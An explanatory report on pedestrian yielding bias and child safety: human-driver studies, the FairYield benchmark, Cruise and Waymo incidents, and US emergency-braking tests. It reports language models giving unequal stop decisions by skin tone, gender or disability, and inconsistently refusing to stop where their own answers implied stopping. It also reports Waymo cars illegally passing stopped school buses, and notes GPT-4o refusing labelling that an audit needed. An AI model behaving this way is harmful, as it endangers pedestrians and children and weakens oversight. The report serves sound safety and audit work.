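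*Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment by the same team at another Portland crossing, this time with women as well as men. Before the crossing was marked, a car stopped in 60 of 319 trials, with no clear difference by race. After the city painted stripes and a stop line and put up signs, a car stopped in 396 of 409 trials. The average wait was then between 7.8 and 8.8 seconds for each group of Black and white men and women. The 32 percent longer wait from the earlier experiment did not recur, although the sample was more than four times as large.

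At the marked crossing, however, the first car stopped for 59 percent of white pedestrians and 49 percent of Black pedestrians. Drivers also differed in where they stopped, which a simple count of stops would not show. Those who stopped for a Black man pulled up beyond the stop line 71 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a white man. The line was about three metres back from the junction, so these cars were closer to the pedestrian but not necessarily on the crossing.

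In *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), Coughenour and colleagues studied how drivers behaved once a pedestrian was already in the road. One Black and one white woman crossed multilane roads in a rich and a poor part of Las Vegas. In the rich area, at least one car drove through during 20.6 percent of the Black woman's crossings and 2.9 percent of the white woman's, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017). Those percentages match seven and one out of 34 crossings. In the poor area there was no significant difference. With only one woman in each group, any other difference between them, such as walking pace, would look like an effect of race.

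A later Las Vegas study, *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, recorded 461 cars. Drivers yielded to white pedestrians 31 percent of the time and to non-white pedestrians 25 percent of the time. By a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

Haddad, Podnar and colleagues avoided the problem of having so few volunteers by filming ordinary traffic for *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*. They recorded two junctions in Austin, Texas, for 1,296 hours in 2024 and analysed 2,767 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Drivers failed to yield to 12.5 percent of light-skinned people, 16.2 percent of people with medium skin tones and 16.9 percent of dark-skinned people. After adjustment for age, gender, time of day, visible signs of homelessness and whether the person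 was crossing legally, drivers were 22 percent more likely to fail to yield to people with medium or dark skin. But the adjustment left out other differences between pedestrians, such as most of their clothing, and the assistants who judged whether a driver had yielded could see the pedestrian's skin.

All five studies found drivers treating Black or darker-skinned pedestrians worse on some measure, but the measure differed between studies, and researchers who record several measures are more likely to find a gap by chance. Some bias among American drivers seems likely, but its size and the harm it does are very uncertain. A driver's failure to yield usually delays a pedestrian by a few seconds, and Kahn and colleagues list as an open question whether biased yielding leads to more injuries and deaths.

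These studies offer almost no evidence about children. In Austin, only 39 of the 17,251 crossings analysed involved someone who looked under 18, and a vehicle was present in about nine of those.

### A test that changes only the description of the pedestrian

A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. A vision-language model also accepts images. Some researchers want to use these models in driving decisions because their general knowledge might help in situations that are rare in driving data. But that knowledge can include human stereotypes.

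*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, by Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, introduces FairYield, a set of tests for this problem. They started with 23,812 street images from three public collections, each with one labelled pedestrian. They selected 3,346 for their "all else being equal" test, in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers deleted mentions of the pedestrian's gender and dropped scenes whose descriptions already implied that the driver had to stop, which left 3,157.

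They then made copies of each description and added one characteristic of the pedestrian to each copy. The characteristics included five labels for skin tone and nine for age, one of which was "child". Since everything else in the text stayed the same, any change in a model's answer about stopping must come from the added words.

The upper half of the table shows the results of this test for four language models, and the lower half shows the results of a different test, which used images, for four vision-language models. The typical rate is the median across groups.

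| Model | Input | Typical stop rate | Examples of differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | About 70% | 61% for women, 92% with no gender given, 10% for "paralysed" |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Text | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men |
| GPT-4o | Text | Almost 100% | About half a point between some religions |
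| Qwen-3-VL | Image | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | Image | 15% | 20% for "Black", 10% for "White" |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Image | 8% | 7% for "fair white" skin, 0% for dark skin |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Image | 1% | 50% for "Indian", under 4% for most other ethnicities |

Qwen-3's gaps are far too large to be chance. Across 3,157 scenes, the model stopped nearly 1,000 fewer times when the pedestrian was described as female than when no gender was given. GPT-4o's half-percentage-point differences amount to about 16 scenes. Yoldas and colleagues compared many pairs of groups, and about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance even if a model treated everyone alike.

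They turned each model's output into a decision by taking whichever answer, yes or no, had the higher probability, which may have enlarged Qwen-3's gaps. If "yes" has a probability of 51 percent for one description and 49 percent for another, the decisions differ even though the probabilities are nearly the same. A car that stopped whenever "yes" had a probability above 10 percent might treat groups much more equally, but it would also stop more often for people who did not intend to cross.

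The test can't measure unnecessary stops, because the pedestrian went on to cross in every scene. A model that always answered "stop" would score 100 percent for every group. The near-perfect results for Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o are therefore weaker evidence of fairness than they appear, much like a miss rate published without the number of false activations.

Adding a word to a description can also change more than the trait being tested. It is close to a contradiction to say that a paralysed pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, so Qwen-3's 10 percent may partly reflect confusion about whether the person was going to cross. This explanation doesn't work for gender or skin tone, which have no bearing on whether someone is about to cross.

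Qwen-3's stop rate differed significantly by both skin tone and age, and Mistral's was lower for some age groups. The paper gives detailed rates for only some characteristics and does not include a rate for children. A car has no good reason to yield more readily to a light-skinned adult than to a dark-skinned one, but it does have a reason to be more careful around a child, who may run out without looking. The aim is therefore equal treatment across skin tones, but a regulator could want cars to stop more often for children than for adults.

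### A test of consistency on images

Because photographs are harder to alter than text, Yoldas and colleagues tested vision-language models for "self-consistency" on all 23,812 images. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether the car had to stop for the person to cross safely. When the answer to both was yes, they asked separately whether the car should stop and which group the pedestrian belonged to. A consistent model would answer "stop" for every group.

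In 70 to 99 percent of typical cases where the models' answers implied that the car needed to stop, they then answered that it should not. This inconsistency is a much bigger fault than any of the differences between groups. Qwen-2.5-VL's stopping rates of 7 percent for "fair white" skin and 0 percent for dark skin resemble the bias in the American field studies, but a car that drove past 93 percent of the light-skinned people who needed it to stop would be unfit for the road anyway.

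The direction of the bias also varied. SPHINX's stop rate was twice as high for people it labelled Black as for people it labelled white. The models assigned these labels, and nobody checked them against the real people. If a model tends to label a dim, distant figure as dark-skinned, its low stop rate for dark skin could be due to the poor light. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may influence this test and that it is less robust than the text-based test.

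GPT-4o could not complete the image test because it refused to answer questions about a pedestrian's gender or ethnicity. This safeguard against misuse also blocks any audit that relies on the model's own labels. An auditor would need labels from human annotators or permission to switch off the safeguard.

### From the benchmark to cars on the road

FairYield is a warning about a possible design and does not measure any existing car. Seven of the eight models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a vehicle. The exception, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The study did not train any of the models for driving, and each judged a single image or a few sentences, whereas a car follows a pedestrian over time. Yoldas and colleagues cite research papers such as *DriveLM* and *Senna* to show that developers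 are turning to such models, but these papers do not establish that vehicles in service use them to decide whether to yield. A regulator would have to ask each manufacturer what information reaches the software that makes the decision.

Camera images could realistically lead to such bias, however, because some research systems have one model describe the scene and another choose the action. The model that wrote FairYield's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times in 3,346 scenes without being asked to. On average, the models stopped more often when the description omitted the pedestrian's group. Yoldas and colleagues therefore propose filtering out such details before the decision. Filtering out skin tone would lose nothing useful, but filtering out age would remove the word "child", which is a good reason to slow down.

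A rule that measured only detection would not capture any of these differences, because the miss rate was effectively zero for every group. The text test always included the pedestrian in the description, and the image test counted only cases in which the model's answers showed that it had already recognised someone who needed the car to stop.

A regulator could test how finished automated cars yield by repeating the Portland experiment with them, recording the wait and the stopping distance as well as whether the car stopped. The test would need more crossings than most of the human studies had. Detecting a gap like the one between 59 and 49 percent with 80 percent probability takes about 390 crossings per group, and detecting one between 99 and 98 percent takes about 2,300. The test would also need many more than three pedestrians in each group. Unlike human drivers, the software can be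 run on the same recorded scene thousands of times, so a manufacturer could do much of this testing in simulation by changing only the pedestrian's appearance. The result would depend on how closely the simulated skin, clothing and light matched what the car's cameras record on a street.

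## Driverless cars and children on US roads

The detectors and language models in the experiments above were research software. The best evidence on how finished vehicles drive around children comes from two American driverless taxi companies: Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the best-documented cases, the car detected the child or the school bus, and the dispute is about how it drove before or after detecting them.

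Two federal agencies have investigated. NHTSA can demand information from a company and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

### Cruise's internal safety assessments

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about children. According to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, Cruise staff wrote in one of them that its cars "may not exercise additional care around children" and might need to tell children from adults to do so. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* adds that Cruise was concerned that its cars might drive too fast near children and that it had too little data on situations involving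 them. After running simulations, Cruise staff could not rule out that a fully autonomous car "might have struck the child".

Some of the evidence points to a failure after detection, although press reports presented the problem mainly as trouble detecting children. In a test described in The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h). A miss rate would not include this collision, because the software had detected the dummy.

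The Intercept also reported that Cruise ran fewer cars in the daytime so they would encounter fewer children. That would reduce the number of children hit without making any single encounter safer. A regulator who saw only the fleet's total collisions could mistake the schedule change for an improvement in the software.

Cruise's spokesperson, Erik Moser, told the news site TheStreet that the report misrepresented the company's practices, and the company denied that its cars failed to detect children or to take appropriate care around them. The quotations are good evidence that Cruise's staff saw a hazard, but they don't include the number of children its cars encountered, so they can't show how often a car would have hit one.

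NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians of any age. When it opened the case in October 2023, it had four reports, including two of crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2023). The agency acknowledged that it did not know how many relevant incidents there had been. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* said this was partly because the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by autonomous vehicles. By the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, its total had risen to 1,113 incidents, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025). Nearly all the reports behind that total came from Cruise.

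### Waymo and stopped school buses

Children leaving a school bus may cross the road in front of it, where the bus hides them from other traffic. State laws such as Texas's therefore require drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus shows its stop signals. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt.

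Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After this release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the bus's stop arm was still out.

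Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It also pointed out that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but no camera or lidar can detect a child still hidden behind the bus, and the law requires drivers to stop whether or not they see anyone.

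The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service and said its updated software did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

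One of the later violations had a different cause, a human error. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence from video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who advises cars in unclear situations. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A test of the car's software alone would not have found this error.

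Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. This somewhat supports Waymo's argument that people are worse at obeying the rule, though a single morning can't establish how often either people or Waymo's cars break it.

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the fault. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. However, the total number of incidents is not public.

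The later incidents show that the correction did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and almost a year passed between the correction and the query. If the cars committed 10 violations a month before the correction and 3 a month afterwards, there would be 20 before it and 27 in the next nine months of school. Most violations would then come after the correction, even though it had cut the rate by 70 percent. A growing fleet would add more. To judge the correction, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

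### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is preliminary and draws on video from the school and the car. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and headed north at 17 mph (27 km/h). The weather was clear and the road was dry.

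Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Suburban stood between her and the approaching Waymo car and probably hid her until she entered the Waymo's lane. She came from the Waymo's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The NTSB recorded minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

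Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has confirmed the initial speed and the braking, but its preliminary account does not include the time of detection or the speed at impact.

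Waymo's comparison is plausible as far as it goes. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second every second, as in the earlier stopping example, the gap between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the human starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later. But the comparison appears to assume that the human would also have been travelling at 17 mph, and a small change in that speed makes a large difference. Under constant braking, the speeds follow this rule:

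(speed at impact)² = (starting speed)² − *k*

Here *k* depends on how hard the car brakes and over what distance. For the Waymo car, *k* is at least 17² − 6², or 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at 15.9 mph or less, so a Waymo car travelling at 15 mph would not have hit her. For the modelled human, *k* is 17² − 14², or 93. A human with those reactions who had slowed to 11 mph would have hit her at about 5 mph, no harder than the Waymo car, but one driving at 25 mph would have hit her at 23 mph or more.

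The speed limit was 15 mph in the school zone and 25 mph just beyond it. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of the school zone, which the car had left roughly two seconds earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably going faster than 15 mph inside the zone, but the NTSB has not said whether it was.

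Speed is also central to the federal investigation. NHTSA opened it five days after the collision to examine whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Even if a car instantly detected every visible child, it could still be going too fast to avoid hitting one hidden from view. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol also reviewed the collision with Waymo, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

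### Pedestrian injuries across Waymo's fleet

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's figure is 93 percent lower, a reduction it marks as statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 84 to 97 percent, by a standard calculation for random counts that treats the estimate of 93 crashes as exact.

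The human figure is partly an estimate. Waymo started from police records, left out motorways, gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raised the total because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the human figure would be about 63, and Waymo's would still be 89 percent lower. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, which matters because many pedestrian collisions happen after dark.

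In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, the Waymo cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers. The figure covers crashes of all kinds, most of which did not involve pedestrians, but it makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage is due to the company's own research methods.

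Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the pedestrian's age, skin tone or any other personal characteristic. The reduction for children could therefore be much smaller than the overall reduction. Nationally, about 9 percent of injured pedestrians are children. If the same share applied in Waymo's cities, between eight and nine of the 93 crashes expected of human drivers would have involved children. The Santa Monica collision should be one of Waymo's seven, because the company reported a minor injury. The table shows what the figures would mean for children if that was the only one of the seven to involve a child, or if one or two others did too.

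| Children among the seven | Reduction for children | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 35% to almost 100% |
| 2 | 77% | 16% to 97% |
| 3 | 65% | −2% to 93% |

If three of the seven pedestrians were children, the data could not rule out that Waymo cars injure children as often as human drivers do, even though the result for all pedestrians would be unchanged. If only one were a child, Waymo cars would almost certainly be safer for children than human drivers are, but it would be unclear whether the improvement was as large as for adults. Publishing the ages would therefore be of limited use until the cars have driven much further.

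Because the numbers are so small, the classification of one crash also matters. Police reported no injuries in the Santa Monica crash, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), while federal records list minor injuries. Under the police version, the crash might not have counted.

The school bus violations don't appear in these figures because nobody was hurt. Seven injuries in 271 million miles is strong evidence that Waymo cars seldom injure pedestrians, but the cars could still have a serious fault in one uncommon situation.

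### What companies have to report

NHTSA gets most of its crash data on automated vehicles through its Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes since 2021. At first, driverless taxi companies had to report any physical contact. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for police reports on human drivers, as Teoh and colleagues explain. California had required companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes since 2014 if they caused any injury or any amount of property damage.

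The federal reports are hard to use for comparing groups of pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents because companies often filed several reports on one crash. They identified the crashes involving pedestrians by reading the written descriptions, and warn that this method can't keep up as fleets grow. Identifying crashes involving children in the same way would depend on whether each company had mentioned the person's age. Waymo's report on an injured cyclist in Miami Beach in July 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, gives the severity of the injury and the movements of each vehicle, but its description omits the cyclist's age and skin tone.

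Waymo notes that the reports also record only the worst injury in each crash, so they can't be used to count injured people. The reporting form had no postcode field between June and September 2025. Researchers could use postcodes to compare neighbourhoods, though this is a poor substitute for knowing who was hit.

Calculating a rate also requires knowing the distance driven, and no national rule requires companies to report it. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Without Cruise's mileage, even a complete list of the children its cars hit would not have shown whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

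Near misses are even harder for NHTSA to track. A car that passes a school bus without touching anyone has not crashed, and the agency learned from television that driverless cars were doing this. Much of the later evidence came from the Austin school district, whose buses have cameras that film passing vehicles. When a child runs out in front of a driverless car on an ordinary street, there is usually no such camera, although the car itself may have recorded the incident.

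NHTSA can obtain those recordings once it has opened an investigation. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, the agency demanded video of school bus incidents that the Standing General Order did not cover, from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to turn a count of violations into a rate. For each incident, it requested the time, location, software version and number of injuries, but not the age or skin tone of the people nearby. Waymo had to answer or risk a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

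## Automatic braking tests and the child mannequin

Track tests can find a weakness in a car before it goes on sale, whereas regulators learn of it from crash reports only after a car has hit someone. One US standard, NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, already includes tests with a child-sized mannequin. To comply, a car must brake for standardised mannequins that testers place or move in front of it. The standard, formally Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), covers vehicles weighing up to 4,536 kg fully loaded and is due to bind most makers from 1 September 2029.

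The table gives the pedestrian tests in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* as of August 2026. The text comes from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| Scenario | Mannequin | Light | Car's speed | Mannequin's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right, 25% overlap | Adult | Daylight | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Crossing from the right, 50% overlap | Adult | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h |
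| Crossing from the left, 50% overlap | Adult | Daylight | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h |
| Crossing from the right from behind parked cars, 50% overlap | Child | Daylight | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Standing in the road, facing away, 25% overlap | Adult | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 10–55 km/h | 0 |
| Walking along the road, away from the car, 25% overlap | Adult | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h |

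Overlap is the point on the car's front that would hit the mannequin if the car did not brake. At 50 percent that point is the middle of the front, and at 25 percent it is a quarter of the way in from one side.

Counting each kind of lighting separately, only one of the 12 tests uses the child mannequin. All six tests in the dark use the adult mannequin. "Dark" means 0.2 lux or less, roughly the light of a full moon, and daylight means at least 2,000 lux. No test covers the light levels in between, which include most streets with working lamps. In 2019, 40 percent of the pedestrians killed by the front of a light vehicle died in the dark on a lit road, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 document that explains the rule. NHTSA expects a car that passes in near-total darkness to do at least as well under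 street lamps.

The standard also requires the system to brake whenever a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. This general requirement covers a child at night as well as an adult, but only the track tests require the car to avoid the collision.

### How demanding the child test is

In the child test, two dummy cars are parked in a row at the roadside. The child mannequin walks out one metre in front of the farther car, so both cars are between it and the approaching vehicle.

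The layout allows a rough estimate of how much warning the vehicle gets. At the closest permitted spacing, the parked cars are 2.2 metres to the right of the line along which the vehicle's centre travels. If they hide the child completely, a camera two metres behind the front bumper first sees the child about 2.3 metres from that line. The child then takes about 1.65 seconds to reach the middle of the vehicle's path. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 23 metres. It needs 21 metres to stop, assuming the same half-second reaction and braking as in the earlier examples. At 60 km/h, it would have 27 metres and need 28. The upper limit of 50 km/h is therefore close to the highest speed at which a vehicle braking this way could stop in time.

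A child's small size makes the task harder. When the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the camera is about 25 metres from the child when the child comes into view. At that distance, a child 1.10 metres tall would be 44 pixels tall in an image from the camera in the earlier example. Li and colleagues excluded people who appeared that small from their comparison.

A running child would be even harder to avoid than a walking one. The standard includes an adult running from the left at 8 km/h in clear view, but its child only walks. A child running out from behind the parked cars at 8 km/h would be visible for little more than a second, and by the same estimate a vehicle initially travelling at 50 km/h would hit the child at about 33 km/h.

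Testers also hold the vehicle's speed within 1.6 km/h of the chosen value until the vehicle warns the driver or brakes. The test therefore does not measure whether a driverless car would normally have slowed to 25 km/h beside a row of parked cars. FMVSS 127 has no test like the Santa Monica collision, in which the girl crossed quickly from the car's left, because the child mannequin always walks and comes from the right.

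A more important problem for comparing groups is that the tests always place the child behind parked cars and the adult in the open. If a car stops for the adult at 60 km/h but for the child only at 40 km/h, the tests can't show how much of the difference is due to the child's size and how much to the parked cars. One extra test, with either the child in the open or the adult behind the cars, would separate the two effects.

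### No contact, on every run

A car fails if it touches the mannequin at all. NHTSA may choose any speed in the permitted range, and if it repeats a test, the car has to pass each time.

Carmakers and their suppliers wanted a more lenient rule. Several supported the method NHTSA used in its consumer ratings, which required a car to meet the performance target in at least five of seven runs. A car that hits the mannequin in one run out of ten would pass that test about 97 percent of the time, but it would complete seven runs without any contact only 48 percent of the time. If NHTSA ran the test just once, the same car would pass 90 percent of the time, so the strictness of a no-contact rule depends in practice on how many runs the agency conducts.

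NHTSA acknowledged that repeated runs would give it more statistical power to describe a car's performance. It still rejected a rule that tolerated some failures, arguing that a mature technology should work every time on a dry track with clean sensors. This is reasonable as a minimum standard, but a pass-or-fail result does not show whether the miss rate is higher for children than for adults.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, proposed that cars be required to avoid hitting the mannequin only at speeds up to 30 km/h. Above that speed, a car could hit it at up to 25 km/h, which the Alliance said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10 percent. MEMA, a suppliers' association, argued that nobody could guarantee avoiding a collision at higher speeds in poor light or when something blocks the view. Other companies warned that cars would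 have to brake earlier, on weaker evidence, and would more often brake unnecessarily.

NHTSA replied that hitting a person is not acceptable at any speed. It also relied on a 1972 federal appeals court decision, *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, which held that the agency may set standards that require better technology than makers already have. Its answer on unnecessary braking was less convincing. It said it did not expect the problem in "well-designed systems" and that makers were responsible for preventing it. That does not establish how often a car that meets the no-contact rule would brake unnecessarily.

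Many companies asked NHTSA to follow United Nations Regulation 152, the international rule on automatic braking for cars and vans. By NHTSA's account, that regulation permits low-speed contact in some tests and has a procedure for repeating failed runs. It also lets drivers switch the system off with two deliberate actions, though the system comes back on the next time they start the car. NHTSA refused to copy any of these features, so a car can qualify under the UN rule after touching a mannequin that the US rule would require it to miss. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the UN regulation, and NHTSA concluded that matching it would save fewer people.

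### The limit on unnecessary braking

Two further tests check for false activations. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks in one test, and between two parked dummy cars 4.5 metres apart in the other. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. That is about 2.5 metres per second every second, roughly a third of the hard braking in the examples above.

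The advocacy group Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, because passengers can feel a jolt of 0.25 g. NHTSA answered that smaller decelerations are hard to distinguish from wind and engine drag and are unlikely to cause a crash. The Automotive Safety Council, another industry group, wanted no such tests. It pointed out that Euro NCAP, the European consumer-rating programme, had none because manufacturers could program a car to pass any specific test.

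NHTSA kept the two tests while admitting that they are far from comprehensive. Their main weakness for assessing pedestrian detection is that neither includes a pedestrian or anything that looks like one. A manufacturer could pass both with a confidence threshold for pedestrians so low that the car brakes for litter bins and for children standing safely on the pavement. UN Regulation 152 adds tests on a curve and in a turn. NHTSA called these relevant to real roads but did not adopt them.

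The test between parked cars is also poorly suited to driverless vehicles. Zoox, which develops them, told NHTSA that its software is set to drive more cautiously and might not drive through such a gap at 80 km/h. NHTSA replied that if only software limits a vehicle's speed, the maker must certify its automatic braking up to the speed the vehicle can physically reach.

### How existing cars performed

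In 2023 NHTSA ran the pedestrian tests on six new vehicles, usually five times for each combination of scenario, speed and light. The table gives the highest speed, in km/h, at which each vehicle avoided the mannequin in four of the tests.

| Test, with the top speed required | Nissan Pathfinder | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Toyota Corolla Hybrid | BMW iX | Ford F-150 Lightning | Mazda CX-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
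| Adult crossing from the right, 50% overlap, daylight (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Child from behind parked cars, daylight (50) | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Adult standing, dark, low beams (55) | 20 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 30 | 55 |
| Adult walking along the road, dark, low beams (65) | None | 60 | 65 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

All six vehicles avoided the adult crossing in the open at 60 km/h, but three of them avoided the child only up to 40 km/h. These figures overstate how well some of the vehicles performed, because a few hit the mannequin at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds.

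The Corolla was the only vehicle that passed every pedestrian test. It failed one of the standard's tests for collisions with other vehicles, hitting a dummy car in three of five runs when the dummy braked hard ahead of it at 80 km/h. NHTSA nevertheless took the pedestrian results as proof that makers could meet the requirements. One model out of six is limited evidence, but the Corolla is an ordinary family car, so it is hard to argue that only expensive equipment can pass. The agency estimated that better software would be enough for most vehicles and that about 5 percent would need an added radar.

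The worst results came in the dark with low beams. The Pathfinder hit the adult mannequin walking along the road at every speed tested, although in daylight it had avoided the same mannequin at up to 50 km/h. No one tested the child mannequin in the dark, so the results don't show how small size, parked cars and poor light together affect braking.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, gave NHTSA figures for many more vehicles. It had rated 194 pedestrian braking systems from the 2023 model year in daylight, and 33 of them (17 percent) avoided the mannequin in every test. At night, 12 of 114 (11 percent) did. These ratings combine the institute's own tests with data that manufacturers submitted. The figures support both NHTSA's claim that full avoidance was possible in 2023 and the industry's claim that most cars were not close to achieving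 it consistently.

### Who is missing from the tests

The Alliance asked NHTSA to drop the test with a standing adult in the dark because such deaths were under 5 percent of the total analysed. There were 479 of them from 2014 to 2021, or about 60 a year. NHTSA kept the test, partly because it judged that number large enough. It could defend not testing with a child mannequin at night by pointing out how few children die after dark, but that argument is similar to the one it rejected for adults.

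The number of children is about the same. In 2019, 126 pedestrians under 15 died after being hit by the front of a light vehicle. If about half of them were hit in the dark, as in the more recent figures from Jackson and colleagues, that is roughly 60 deaths that year. A child test in the dark may be technically difficult, but the number of deaths isn't a good reason to leave it out.

Older people die in much larger numbers. According to NHTSA, 934 people aged 65 or over were killed by the front of a light vehicle in 2019. They made up 23 percent of such deaths and 16 percent of the population. Several organisations asked for tests representing older adults who walk more slowly than 3 mph (5 km/h) and disabled people, including wheelchair users. Others asked for tests representing cyclists and motorcyclists.

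NHTSA declined all of these requests for lack of research. It said it did not yet know enough to set achievable requirements for all the ways people move, and that early trials had shown problems with the dummy bicycles and motorcycles. It called the adopted tests "a sound first step". Omitting slow walkers may do limited harm, because an adult-sized person who crosses slowly in the open is visible for longer before reaching the car's path. The omission of wheelchair users is more serious, because a detector trained mainly on people standing up might not recognise the lower and quite different outline of someone seated.

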